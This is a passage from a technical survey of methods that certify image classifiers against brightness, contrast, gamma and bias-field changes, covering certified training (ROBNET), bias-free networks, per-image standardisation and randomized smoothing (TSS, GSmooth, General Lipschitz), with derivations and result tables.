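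α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, but VeriNet was not among the 13 tools in the ranking. Benchmarks enter the competition when somebody proposes them. Since 2024, the main track has included only those that at least half of the participants vote for, and the others can count in a second track. Whether an edition contains a lighting benchmark therefore depends mostly on what the participants are interested in, and says little about how hard lighting proofs are.

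Ladner and colleagues also report a new version of the language in which the competition states its problems. The old version could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, and the new one can. In principle, a problem could now describe a lighting change without a separate transform layer for each picture. For a brightness shift of the four-pixel row, it would be enough to require

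x₂′ − x₁′ = x₃′ − x₂′ = x₄′ − x₃′ = 0.2

and to keep x₁′ between 0.1 and 0.3. All the problems for one classifier could then share a single network file. But a verifier that received a CIFAR-10 problem in this form would start with 3,072 inputs, and it would have to reduce them to a few lighting parameters itself before it could benefit from cheap symbolic bounds and input splitting.

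## Training networks to withstand bias fields: ROBNET

A verifier such as VeriNetBF checks a trained network but cannot make it more robust. Henriksen and Lomuscio therefore built ROBNET, which uses verification during training. It bounds the effect of all permitted bias fields on each training picture and adjusts the network's weights to improve those bounds.

### Training on an upper bound

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce the average loss on the training pictures. Robust training instead reduces the average of the worst loss in each picture's image set:

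minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over p in P of L(f_θ(g(x, p)), y) ].

Finding the inner maximum exactly is about as hard as certifying the image, so training has to use an estimate. Mądry and colleagues used the loss at the worst image their attack found, which is a lower bound on the maximum. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound, computed from a verifier's lower bounds on the margins. Once every margin bound is positive, the image is certified.

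The bound may be far too pessimistic. In the one-pixel network from the background section, IBP gave a worst-case margin of −0.8 when the true value was 0.2. Training with IBP would count that picture as a failure and change the weights, even though the label was already safe.

Over many such corrections, the network changes so that the bound becomes tighter. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared the main certified training methods for L-infinity noise under equal conditions. After IBP training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, sampling showed that at least 0.97% of the neurons switched on or off within the noise box, and IBP's upper limit for this share was 1.26%. The bounds had become nearly exact, but the network classified only 67.49% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.27% after ordinary training.

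Training with tighter bounds does not always produce better networks. CROWN-IBP trains with IBP for the inner neurons and more precise back-substitution for the loss. Mao and colleagues measured its certified accuracy as 32.59% at ε = 8/255, compared with 35.28% for plain IBP, although CROWN-IBP was slightly ahead at ε = 2/255. Earlier studies they cite attribute the problem to the loss surfaces that tighter bounds produce, which are less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights, making gradient descent harder. It was therefore not obvious that tighter bounds would help with bias fields.

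### Why IBP treats a brightness shift as noise

Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that IBP returns the same output bounds for a brightness shift within ±λ as for L-infinity noise of radius λ.

The proof follows from how IBP handles one layer. For a neuron with weights w_i, offset b and inputs between l_i and u_i, the lower bound is

(sum of w_i·l_i over the positive weights) + (sum of w_i·u_i over the negative weights) + b,

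and the upper bound swaps l_i and u_i. A brightness shift enters through a transform layer with a single input β and one neuron per pixel, x_i′ = 1·β + x_i. With β between −λ and λ, the rule gives pixel i the interval from x_i − λ to x_i + λ. Together, these intervals are the L-infinity box of radius λ. IBP passes nothing except intervals from one layer to the next, so all later steps are the same for brightness and for noise, whatever the network looks like. Clipping the pixels first makes no difference, because it changes the two identical boxes in the same way.

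Consider a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂. A brightness shift cancels out,

(x₁ + β) − (x₂ + β) = x₁ − x₂,

so its value does not change at all. IBP lets the first pixel rise by λ while the second falls by λ, and allows a change of ±2λ. A common edge detector multiplies a pixel by 8 and subtracts its eight neighbours. Its weights sum to 0 and their absolute values sum to 16, so with λ = 0.1, IBP allows a change of ±1.6 in a value that stays constant.

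If the training loss depends only on IBP bounds, training against brightness shifts therefore produces the same gradients as training against noise of equal radius and, from the same starting point, the same network. Training for a modest brightness range of ±0.1 is then equivalent to training against noise with a radius more than three times 8/255. At 8/255, Mao and colleagues already get only 48.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with IBP training.

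This training gives no guarantee beyond the radius and does not seem to help there in practice. Mao and colleagues tested their noise-trained networks on digits with 15 kinds of corruption. Certified training improved accuracy on several but failed on brightness, as did training on attacked images. In tests on digits and photographs, both methods left networks less resilient to overall changes in brightness and contrast than ordinary training did.

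The same proof works for contrast and higher-order fields, except that each pixel gets its own radius. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a guide to verifying networks for medical scans, directly models a bias field as a box, with a separate range of factors for each pixel. This box also contains speckled patterns that no scanner coil produces.

### How ROBNET computes its bounds

Henriksen and Lomuscio began by applying CROWN-IBP to bias fields, with the usual transform layer in front of the network. Back-substitution expresses the loss in terms of the field's coefficients, so it accounts for the pixels changing together. But it also has to enclose every undecided ReLU between straight lines, and the IBP bounds determine where those lines go.

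Suppose two pixels have the values 0.6 and 0.5, β lies within ±0.1, and a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its true output is always 0.1. IBP bounds the difference z = x₁ − x₂ between −0.1 and 0.3, so the ReLU might be off. The linear upper bound on the ReLU over that range is 0.75(z + 0.1). Back-substitution correctly finds that z is always 0.1, but the linear bound then gives an output of up to 0.15. The error comes entirely from IBP's loose range for z, and such errors build up in a deep network.

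ROBNET's new method replaces IBP in the inner layers with forward symbolic bounds. These write the two pixels as 0.6 + β and 0.5 + β, so β cancels, the ReLU is known to be on, and no line is needed. For each training picture, the method works as follows:

1. Put the picture's transform layer in front of the network, followed by a clipping layer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x_i′)) for each pixel.
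2. Run IBP, then forward symbolic bounds, and keep the tighter result for every neuron.
3. Use these ranges to place the lines around each undecided ReLU.
4. Back-substitute from the output layer to the coefficients to find, for each wrong class, an upper bound on its lead over the correct class.
5. Add up the positive leads to get the robust loss, multiply it by a weight α, and add the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture.
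6. Adjust the network's weights along the gradient of this total. The gradient also passes through steps 2 to 4, so training can reduce the loss by making the bounds tighter.

A certified picture has no positive leads and adds nothing to the robust loss. ROBNET also omits the robust loss for pictures that the network misclassifies without any change of light. Henriksen and Lomuscio found that both choices improved the results.

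As in VeriNetBF, the forward symbolic bounds cost 2(n_i + 1)F, where F is the cost of running the network once and n_i is the number of inputs. Back-substituting n_b output bounds adds n_b·F, and the ordinary loss adds one more F. The total is

(n_b + 2n_i + 3)F.

For ten classes with one bound each and a field with 16 coefficients, this comes to 45F, compared with 6,157F for noise on a CIFAR-10 image.

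One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set on a medium-sized network took 30 seconds with ordinary training, 97 to 137 seconds with the IBP version and 253 to 273 seconds with the symbolic version. The symbolic version therefore took eight or nine times as long as ordinary training, but this ratio somewhat understates the extra computation. Ordinary training took about the same time on networks with 215,000 and 17 million parameters, so much of the 30 seconds was probably spent on other work, such as loading images. On the largest network, the symbolic version took 703 seconds per pass, or about 39 hours for all 200 passes on a single graphics card.

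### Results on photographs and brain scans

Henriksen and Lomuscio trained each network normally for 200 passes, then with the robust loss for another 200. They gradually widened the range of permitted fields during the first 100 passes of robust training. The fields were the same third-order multiplicative ones as in VeriNetBF, with a constant coefficient within 1 ± δ. They used CIFAR-10 and 7,023 brain MRI slices, which the network sorts into four tumour classes.

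After ordinary training, the medium-sized CIFAR-10 network classified 82.9% of unaltered test images correctly, and the MRI network classified 97.8% correctly. The CIFAR-10 rows below are for α = 1, and all figures are percentages.

| Pictures | δ as printed | Ordinary training, certified | IBP, accuracy | IBP, certified | Symbolic, accuracy | Symbolic, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 65.7 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
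| | 5 | 41.2 | 72.1 | 71.3 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| | 10 | 5.7 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 79.6 | 75.1 |
| | 20 | 0.0 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 78.7 | 70.2 |
| | 40 | 0.0 | 46.3 | 35.2 | 76.6 | 62.9 |
| Brain MRI | 1 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| | 5 | 89.2 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 96.6 |
| | 10 | 17.4 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| | 20 | 1.4 | 95.3 | 71.2 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| | 40 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 44.3 | 97.4 | 96.6 |

At the widest CIFAR-10 setting, raising α to 4 lifted the symbolic version's certified accuracy to 66.1% without reducing its accuracy on unaltered images. None of the five values of α took the IBP version above 35.2%. (One paragraph of the paper credits the IBP version with the better results. This must be a slip, because the tables and Henriksen and Lomuscio's abstract show the opposite.)

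The gap between symbolic bounds and IBP was wider on larger networks. Certified accuracy at the widest setting rose from 56.4% on the smallest CIFAR-10 network to 65.9% on the largest with symbolic bounds, but fell from 41.2% to 34.3% with IBP.

Tighter bounds thus help a great deal with bias fields, although they often do not with noise. The theorem may explain why. IBP is exact in a network's first layer for noise, but for brightness it is exact for a first-layer neuron only if all the neuron's nonzero weights have the same sign. Training can therefore tighten the brightness bounds only by shrinking the weights or by giving up filters that compare pixels, and either is likely to reduce accuracy. Poor tuning of the IBP version is a less likely explanation for the 31-point gap. Mao and colleagues showed that better tuning and implementation can raise IBP's certified accuracy for noise on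 CIFAR-10, but only by about three percentage points at most.

The 0% figures for ordinary training do not show that every picture has a harmful field. Henriksen and Lomuscio computed all certificates with a single pass of symbolic bounds, without branch and bound, and report no attacks on the networks. The symbolic version also had an advantage because it was trained on the same bounds later used to certify it. A stronger verifier would probably raise the figures for ordinary training the most.

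In one MRI result, the symbolic version has a higher certified accuracy at 40 than at 20, which shows how much separate training runs can vary. Because the wider set contains the narrower one, the network trained for the wider range is the better choice for both.

The strength of these fields is uncertain because the tables give δ without a unit. The values can't be literal, because at δ = 1 the constant coefficient could be 0, and the set of perturbed versions of every image would then include the same black picture. The network assigns that picture one label, so it could be certified on at most one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or about a tenth of the test images, rather than 81.3%. The values could instead be percentages, in which case 40 means 0.4 and the constant factor ranges from 0.6 to 1.4, or steps of 1/255, in which case 40 means about 0.157 and the factor ranges from 0.84 to 1.16.

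On either reading, the fields are still mostly uniform changes of contrast. Light that varies only from left to right can change across the picture by at most 8% on one reading and about 3% on the other, which is less than in many MRI scans. A certified accuracy of 96.6% on brain scans therefore does not show that the network would withstand an ordinary scanner's field.

### Networks without bias terms

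Uniform scaling does not need certified training, because removing the network's bias terms makes it harmless. A bias term is the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, and is unrelated to bias fields. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) remove all of these terms in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*.

For any factor c > 0, a weighted sum without a constant satisfies W(cx) = c·Wx. The ReLU satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), because multiplying by a positive number does not change the sign of z. Max-pooling and averaging scale in the same way. Applying these rules layer by layer gives

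f(cx) = c·f(x).

Scaling the input by c multiplies every class score, and therefore the margin, by c, so m(cx) = c·m(x). If the label is correct at c = 1, it is correct for all positive c. This proves robustness to plain contrast changes without a verifier, although IBP could still fail to prove the same result.

Geng and colleagues trained networks with and without bias terms and multiplied the test images by factors from 1 down to 0.0001. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

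| Pictures and network | With bias terms, factor 1 | Factor 0.25 | Factor 0.1 | Without bias terms, all factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 88.12 | 87.07 | 79.52 | 88.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 89.10 | 67.10 | 24.16 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 67.62 | 19.86 | 4.16 | 67.33 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 | 73.82 |

Removing the bias terms lowered accuracy by 1.55 percentage points on ImageNet and by at most 0.3 elsewhere. The ImageNet network therefore has a certified accuracy of 73.82% under darkening by any constant factor. Training ordinary networks on darkened pictures worked about as well for factors between 0.25 and 0.01, but their accuracy has no such guarantee.

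These figures may somewhat understate the accuracy lost in the best current designs. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each neuron's value and adds a learned constant. Either step breaks the scaling rule. Geng and colleagues left batch normalisation out of the CIFAR-100 network and, on ImageNet, mainly used a special initialisation instead. The CIFAR-100 comparison therefore doesn't include any accuracy lost by giving up batch normalisation.

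Preprocessing the pictures can also break the rule. Mao and colleagues, like many others, subtract the mean colour of the CIFAR-10 dataset from every picture before it enters the network. A network without bias terms is then unaffected by contrast changes centred on the dataset mean μ, rather than by plain contrast changes, because the picture μ + c(x − μ) enters the network as c(x − μ).

The guarantee also stops holding once brightening clips a pixel, which happens when c exceeds 1 divided by the brightest pixel value. Darkening never clips pixels, but rounding can erase very dark pictures. The experiment multiplied the pixels as decimal numbers, whereas an 8-bit file rounds them to whole levels. At a factor of 0.001, even a white pixel is only a quarter of one level, so the stored picture would be completely black, and a network without bias terms gives a black picture the same score for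 every class.

The network also cannot use absolute brightness, since it must give x and cx the same label. It could not tell a grey card from a white one, or reproduce the earlier classifier that compared a picture's total brightness with 1.8. Geng and colleagues argue that image classes rarely depend on absolute brightness, and their results on these four datasets support this.

Brightness shifts and uneven fields can still change the label. For uneven fields, however, removing the bias terms makes the verifier's task smaller. Before clipping, dividing all the coefficients of a multiplicative field by the constant one, a₀, does not change the label as long as a₀ is positive. The set that ROBNET and VeriNetBF use then has 15 parameters instead of 16, each with a range of at most

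± δ / (15(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.06, that is about ±0.0043, and the parameter with the widest range is gone. Henriksen and Lomuscio did not compare ROBNET with a network of this kind, so it is unclear how much of ROBNET's gain came from resisting a uniform factor that such a network removes entirely.

### Standardising each picture

A network can keep its bias terms and still ignore uniform changes if an extra step standardises every picture first. The step subtracts the picture's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation:

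z_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / sd(x).

If the light changes to x′ = cx + β with c > 0, the mean becomes c·mean(x) + β and the standard deviation becomes c·sd(x). Then

z_i′ = (c·x_i + β − c·mean(x) − β) / (c·sd(x)) = z_i.

The network receives exactly the same numbers as before, so its output cannot change. This covers brightness shifts, plain contrast and centred contrast together.

The row (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.224, and standardising it gives (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). With c = 0.8 and β = −0.1, the row becomes (0.06, 0.22, 0.38, 0.54), which standardises to the same four numbers. With c = 1.2 and β = 0.1, the last pixel clips at 1 and the standardised row is (−1.39, −0.42, 0.54, 1.27), so the guarantee no longer applies, although the predicted label may well stay the same.

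Subtracting the mean of a whole dataset doesn't have this effect, because that mean stays the same when the light in one picture changes. Normalizing a picture with a single mean and standard deviation removes only changes that all three colour channels share. Using separate values for each channel also removes changes in the tint of the light, but it discards the picture's overall colour, which may help to identify some classes.

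A uniform picture has a standard deviation of 0. Software can add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the result is then only approximately independent of c, and the approximation is worst for pictures with little contrast. Standardising also amplifies noise in such pictures. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a change of 0.01 in one pixel becomes a change of about 0.2 in the network's input.

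Standardising a picture removes its average brightness and contrast, so the drop in accuracy depends on how much the classes differ in these. Geng and colleagues' results don't establish how large that drop is, because their networks discard only a picture's overall scale and keep the ratio of its contrast to its mean brightness.

When an image is standardised, a lamp that brightens one corner also changes the input values of pixels it does not reach, because it raises the mean of the whole image. Standardising also makes it harder to prove that a bias field will not change the label. The step divides by the standard deviation, which involves squares and a square root, so the altered image is no longer linear in the field's coefficients. A verifier built for weighted sums and ReLUs would need additional bounds for this step.

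## Certifying brightness and contrast by random sampling: TSS and its successors

Randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a picture, has the network label each one, and returns the most common label. If the majority is large enough, a short calculation gives a range of changes that cannot overturn it. This method needs only the network's outputs, whereas a verifier needs every weight and has to bound every layer, which takes more work as the network grows. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) used randomized smoothing to certify large networks against brightness and contrast changes.

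### From a majority to a range of brightness

The base classifier h is an ordinary network. Each copy of an image x gets a brightness shift z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that h is most likely to give to x + z. Suppose this label is A, with probability p_A above one half.

When the light changes, the camera delivers x + β. The smoothed classifier adds its random shift z, so h receives x + β + z. The total shift β + z follows the same bell curve as before, moved by β. h still gives each total shift the same label, so the change in light affects only the probabilities of the shifts.

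The calculation assumes nothing about which shifts lead to label A, except that their total probability was p_A. For brightening, the worst case is a network that returns A for every shift below a cut-off and another label above it, because moving the curve upwards takes the most probability from the lowest shifts. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.) Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. The cut-off is then τ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), and after the move label A has at least the probability

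Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − β/τ).

This stays above one half as long as

|β| < τ·Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where the absolute value covers darkening as well, by symmetry. With τ = 0.4 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and the certificate covers all brightness shifts within ±0.51. A range of ±0.4 requires a majority of only 84.1%.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so TSS estimates it from 100,000 random copies and uses a lower confidence bound that is too high in at most 0.1% of cases. If 90,000 copies get label A, the bound is 0.897, which barely shortens the range. If only 1,000 copies are drawn and 900 get label A, the bound is about 0.87 and the range shrinks to about ±0.45.

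### Why the noise goes into the lighting

Randomized smoothing originally added independent noise to every pixel. With noise of standard deviation σ, it certifies all changes whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). A brightness shift adds β to every pixel value, so its Euclidean length is β times the square root of the number of pixel values, or about 55β for a CIFAR-10 image.

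At σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies certifies a length of only 1.9, which corresponds to a brightness shift of 0.034 on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels, that length corresponds to a shift of 0.005, little more than one step in an 8-bit file. Certifying a shift of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 would require noise with a standard deviation almost six times the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything in such images.

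Adding noise to the brightness avoids this problem because the formula no longer depends on the number of pixels. It also reduces accuracy less. In Li and colleagues' tests, the smoothed ImageNet classifier with brightness noise of 0.4 labels 72.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. In their rotation tests, which use pixel noise of 0.5, accuracy on unaltered pictures is 46.2%, although part of that loss may come from blacking out the corners of each picture.

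### Changes that combine into one

The brightness proof used the fact that two shifts, β and then z, equal a single shift β + z. Without such a rule, the votes on the original picture would say nothing about the votes on the altered one. TSS calls a change g(x, p) resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with other parameters:

g(g(x, p), q) = g(x, r),

where r depends on p and q but not on the picture. (The definition also requires r to be a smooth, invertible function of q.) Rotation fails this test. Turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it once by 30 degrees, because each turn has to interpolate between pixels.

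For brightness and contrast together, TSS uses the rule

x′ = e^k·(x + b).

The contrast factor is c = e^k, which is always positive, and the shift b comes before the scaling. Applying the rule with k₁ and b₁, then with k₂ and b₂, gives

e^(k₂)·(e^(k₁)·(x + b₁) + b₂) = e^(k₁+k₂)·(x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂).

Applying two brightness and contrast changes in sequence gives a change of the same form, so the transformation is resolvable. The contrast exponents add, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift. For example, shifting a pixel of 0.5 by 0.1 and then multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.48. Shifting that by 0.2 and multiplying by 1.25 gives 0.85. The combined change has a factor of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and a shift of 0.1 + 0.2/0.8 = 0.35, which also gives 0.85.

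Clipping breaks the rule. For example, brightening the pixels (0.5, 0.9) by 0.2 and clipping them gives (0.7, 1). A random shift of −0.2 then produces (0.5, 0.8), which no brightness shift of the original pair can produce. The vote on the clipped picture therefore includes copies with no counterpart in the vote on the original. Li and colleagues leave clipping out of their lighting changes, so their certificates hold only for changes that keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The random shifts may push pixels outside that range, because they happen inside the smoothed classifier.

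Rounding to 8 bits has a similar effect. At a contrast factor of 0.1, pixels at levels 100 and 104 both become level 10. Multiplying by 10 should restore the original levels, but it returns both pixels to level 100.

### Brightness with contrast

If the altered picture has contrast factor e^k, the composition rule changes the standard deviation of the brightness noise from τ to e^(−k)·τ. Darkening the picture by a factor of 0.8, for example, raises the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.5. The total change then follows a bell curve with a different center and width, so the formula for brightness alone no longer applies.

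TSS deals with the width first. When the curve gets wider, the worst base classifier returns label A only for shifts close to zero, and the guaranteed probability falls to

p̃ = 2Φ(e^k·Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2)) − 1 for k ≤ 0.

When it gets narrower, the worst classifier returns A only for large shifts in either direction:

p̃ = 2(1 − Φ(e^k·Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A/2))) for k > 0.

The second step treats the move as before, now in two directions. With noise of standard deviation σ in k, the majority survives if

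√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)·τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

This condition applies to one pair of k and b. To cover a whole rectangle of pairs, TSS replaces e^(−k) with 1 whenever it exceeds 1. The left side then grows with the size of either change, and the right side shrinks as the contrast change grows, so it is enough to check the largest b with each of the two extreme contrast factors.

Suppose both noise levels are 0.4, p_A is 0.9, and the certificate should cover factors from 0.8 to 1.25 and shifts b within ±0.2.

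| | Factor 0.8 | Factor 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness noise after rescaling | 0.50 (the check uses 0.40) | 0.32 |
| Guaranteed probability p̃ | 0.812 | 0.875 |
| Left side of the condition | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Right side of the condition | 0.88 | 1.15 |

The left side is smaller in both columns, so the certificate holds. It would still hold if the range of b grew to about ±0.27, roughly half the ±0.51 certified for brightness alone with the same majority. With p_A = 0.85, the proof fails at factor 0.8, where the right side drops to 0.68.

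To certify wider ranges, the network must choose label A on nearly every random sample. For contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.67 and b within ±0.4, with noise still at 0.4, it must do so on 99.88% of samples. Raising the noise to 0.6 lowers this to 98.6%, but the network then has to recognise pictures with much more extreme lighting.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Li and colleagues trained their base classifiers on pictures with random lighting changes and penalized different predictions for different copies of the same picture. They evaluated them on 500 test pictures from each dataset. The attacks in the table search the permitted range for a harmful setting. All figures are percentages.

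| Pictures | Permitted changes | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | brightness ±0.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 96.6 |
| | and contrast 0.5 to 1.5 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | brightness ±0.4 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 42.6 |
| | and contrast 0.6 to 1.4 | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 9.6 |
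| ImageNet | brightness ±0.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 74.4 | 18.4 |
| | and contrast 0.6 to 1.4 | 61.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 0.0 |

These ranges describe the change as c·x + β, which adds the shift after scaling, so β generally differs from b in the certificate's formula. At a scaling factor of 0.6, a final shift of 0.4 corresponds to b = 0.67.

For brightness alone, the certified accuracy is within half a percentage point of the accuracy under attack, so a better proof could barely raise the certified accuracy. When contrast also changes, the gap is seven points on ImageNet. Handwritten digits are an easy case, since even the ordinary network keeps more than 93% accuracy under attack.

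Most of the improvement over the ordinary network probably comes from training on altered images. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) compared a smoothed classifier with an unsmoothed network given the same kind of training, using gamma correction as the lighting change. The two withstood almost the same range of changes in tests, so in that experiment smoothing provided a proof of robustness but added very little robustness.

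The noise level has a fairly modest effect. On ImageNet, raising the brightness noise from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered certified accuracy for shifts of ±0.4 from 70.2% to 67.6%. For contrast alone, with factors from 0.6 to 1.4, the same increase raised certified accuracy from 58.4% to 65.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 72.8% to 68.6%.

Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy of at most 74% for Semantify-NN on MNIST, with brightness within ±0.5 and contrast within only ±5%. The comparison favours TSS because Semantify-NN must also cover clipped images.

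If no pixel values are clipped, standardising each picture gives the same guarantee with a single run of the network. Smoothing is worth the extra runs only if standardising would lower accuracy too much, or if the certificate must cover changes that standardising does not remove.

Blur and translation are two such changes, and both are resolvable under suitable definitions, as is their combination with brightness and contrast. For CIFAR-10 pictures with slight blur, translations of up to five pixels, and brightness and contrast changes within ±10%, TSS reached a certified accuracy of 58.2%. The same training also helped with weather and other corruptions that the certificate doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of corrupted pictures that includes fog, snow and frost, the smoothed classifier labelled 67.4% correctly at the highest severity, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network.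 On the ImageNet version, the figures were 21.9% and 18.3%, while AugMix, a training method without certificates, reached 25.7%.

### Gamma correction and 8-bit pictures

Gamma correction raises every pixel value to the same power:

x′ = x^γ.

At γ = 2 a pixel of 0.5 falls to 0.25, and at γ = 0.5 it rises to 0.71. Black and white stay where they are, so no pixel ever leaves the valid range and clipping is unnecessary. Two corrections combine by multiplication, since (x^γ)^δ = x^(γδ). Taking logarithms of the powers would turn this into addition and allow normal noise, but Muravev and Petiushko draw γ directly from a Rayleigh distribution, a lopsided curve over the positive numbers, with its median set to 1. The certified range then runs from

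√(ln p_A / ln ½) to √(ln(1 − p_A) / ln ½).

With a 90% majority, the certificate covers every γ from 0.39 to 1.82. This range extends farther towards brightening than darkening, because γ can fall from 1 by a factor of about 2.6 but rise by a factor of only 1.82.

If the altered pixels are stored as decimal numbers, certified accuracy is 81% on CIFAR-10 for γ from 0.154 to 2.44, and 63% on ImageNet for γ from 0.1 to 2.68. Storing the images with 8 bits per colour channel changes these results drastically because rounding breaks the composition rule. To repair the proof, Muravev and Petiushko smooth twice. An inner vote with pixel noise of 0.25 makes the label insensitive to small rounding errors, and an outer vote samples values of γ. They measure the size of the rounding errors and allow for the 10% of cases in which the errors exceed their limit.

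Each outer draw needs its own inner vote, so the number of evaluations is the number of outer draws times the number of inner draws. With 40 outer and 50 inner draws, and the same 0.1% error level for the votes, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13% for γ from 0.71 to 1.33. Loosening the error level to 1% raised it to 20%. At the 1% level, certified accuracy was 33% for the narrower range from 0.86 to 1.15.

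This collapse is partly due to the small number of draws. Certifying the range from 0.71 to 1.33 requires a majority of about 71%. Allowing for rounding and for errors in the inner vote raises this to about 82%, which 40 draws can prove at the 0.1% level only if they are unanimous. More computing power would allow more draws and so increase the figure, though the base classifier would still have to be accurate under the pixel noise. Still, the results suggest that certificates for stored pictures could be much weaker than the published figures for brightness and contrast, which don't account for rounding.

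### GSmooth: changes without a formula

Rotation and many kinds of blur are not resolvable, and some have no convenient formula. TSS handles rotation by testing many closely spaced angles, calculating how much the pixels can change between neighbouring angles, and covering that difference with pixel noise. It can also add brightness noise. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 63.6% for rotations of up to 30 degrees, and including brightness shifts of ±0.2 lowers it only to 61.4%.

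This approach needs a new calculation for each kind of change. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, replace the change with a neural network trained to imitate it. The imitation has the form

g(x, p) = H(F₁(p) + F₂(x)),

where F₁ encodes the parameters, F₂ encodes the picture, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the altered picture. Two successive changes then combine almost by addition in the space of codes. To cover the remaining mismatch, GSmooth adds random noise to the code as well, with one number for each pixel value. It divides the usual certified range by a factor M*, which is 1 if there is no mismatch and grows with it.

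Strictly, the certificate applies to the images that the imitation produces. Hao and colleagues bound the effect of the imitation error and conclude that it is negligible in practice. GSmooth needs no imitation for a plain brightness shift, where M* equals 1 and the formula is the same as in TSS.

### General Lipschitz: bounding the rate of change

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) also covers resolvable changes, but replaces the separate proof for each one with a numerical procedure. The probability of label A can fall only so fast as the lighting parameters move away from "no change". At any point, the rate is at most the product of a function of the current probability and a function of the parameters. Adding up this bound along a path from the original lighting to the altered lighting gives an upper limit on the total drop. If the probability would still be above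 one half after a drop of that size, the certificate holds for the whole path.

To find the largest rate, the procedure again constructs the worst base classifier. It draws many random parameters and calculates how quickly each draw's probability would change as the lighting changes. It then sorts the draws by this number and assigns label A from the top down until the share of draws labeled A equals the current probability of label A. For brightness, the worst case has an exact formula, which again agrees with TSS.

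Korzh and colleagues compared the methods at equal ranges, again on 500 test pictures per dataset. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Pictures and change | TSS | Muravev and Petiushko | GSmooth | General Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, brightness ±0.4 | 68 | – | 67 | 69 |
| ImageNet, contrast 0.6 to 1.4 | – | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| ImageNet, both | 59 | – | 62 | 62 |
| ImageNet, γ from 1 to 2 | – | 54 | – | 66 |
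| ImageNet, γ from 0.5 to 1 | – | 61 | – | 66 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 86.6 | – | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 83.4 | – | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100, brightness | 43.8 | – | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-100, both | 38.0 | – | 41.4 | 41.6 |

The brightness rows differ by at most 2.4 percentage points. We can learn little about the methods from these differences, because all three use the same formula for brightness and, with 500 pictures, the standard error of each figure is about two points on ImageNet.

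For brightness with contrast, both newer methods beat TSS by two to four points on all three datasets. This is probably because TSS assumes one worst-case base classifier for the width of the bell curve and then a different one for its position, and no single classifier can be both. The gain is larger for gamma correction, at 12 points for darkening and 5 for brightening. Korzh and colleagues also certify gamma correction combined with other changes, such as γ from 0.8 to 1.4 with contrast factors from 0.6 to 2, reaching 62% on ImageNet.

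That combination works because a scaled power of a scaled power is still a scaled power. Gamma with a brightness shift does not compose this way, because adding a constant and raising to a power, then doing both again, generally cannot be reduced to a single shift and power. General Lipschitz therefore cannot certify gamma with a brightness shift directly.

Its certificates are also slightly less strict than those of TSS, because it estimates the bounds on the rate of change numerically, from random draws on a grid of parameters. Korzh and colleagues found that using more draws or a finer grid made little difference.

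### Uneven light

The composition rule also determines which bias fields smoothing can handle. The polynomial fields in VeriNetBF and ROBNET do not compose, because the product of two third-order polynomials is generally of higher order. The fields in the X-ray attack of Tian and colleagues do compose if the attack does not warp them, because they are exponentials of polynomials and applying two of them adds their coefficients. The exponential would be awkward to handle in a verifier, but it makes the smoothing proof as easy as the one for brightness.

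With independent normal noise of standard deviation σ_t in each coefficient a_t, the result in TSS for several additive parameters gives the condition

√(Σ(a_t/σ_t)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).
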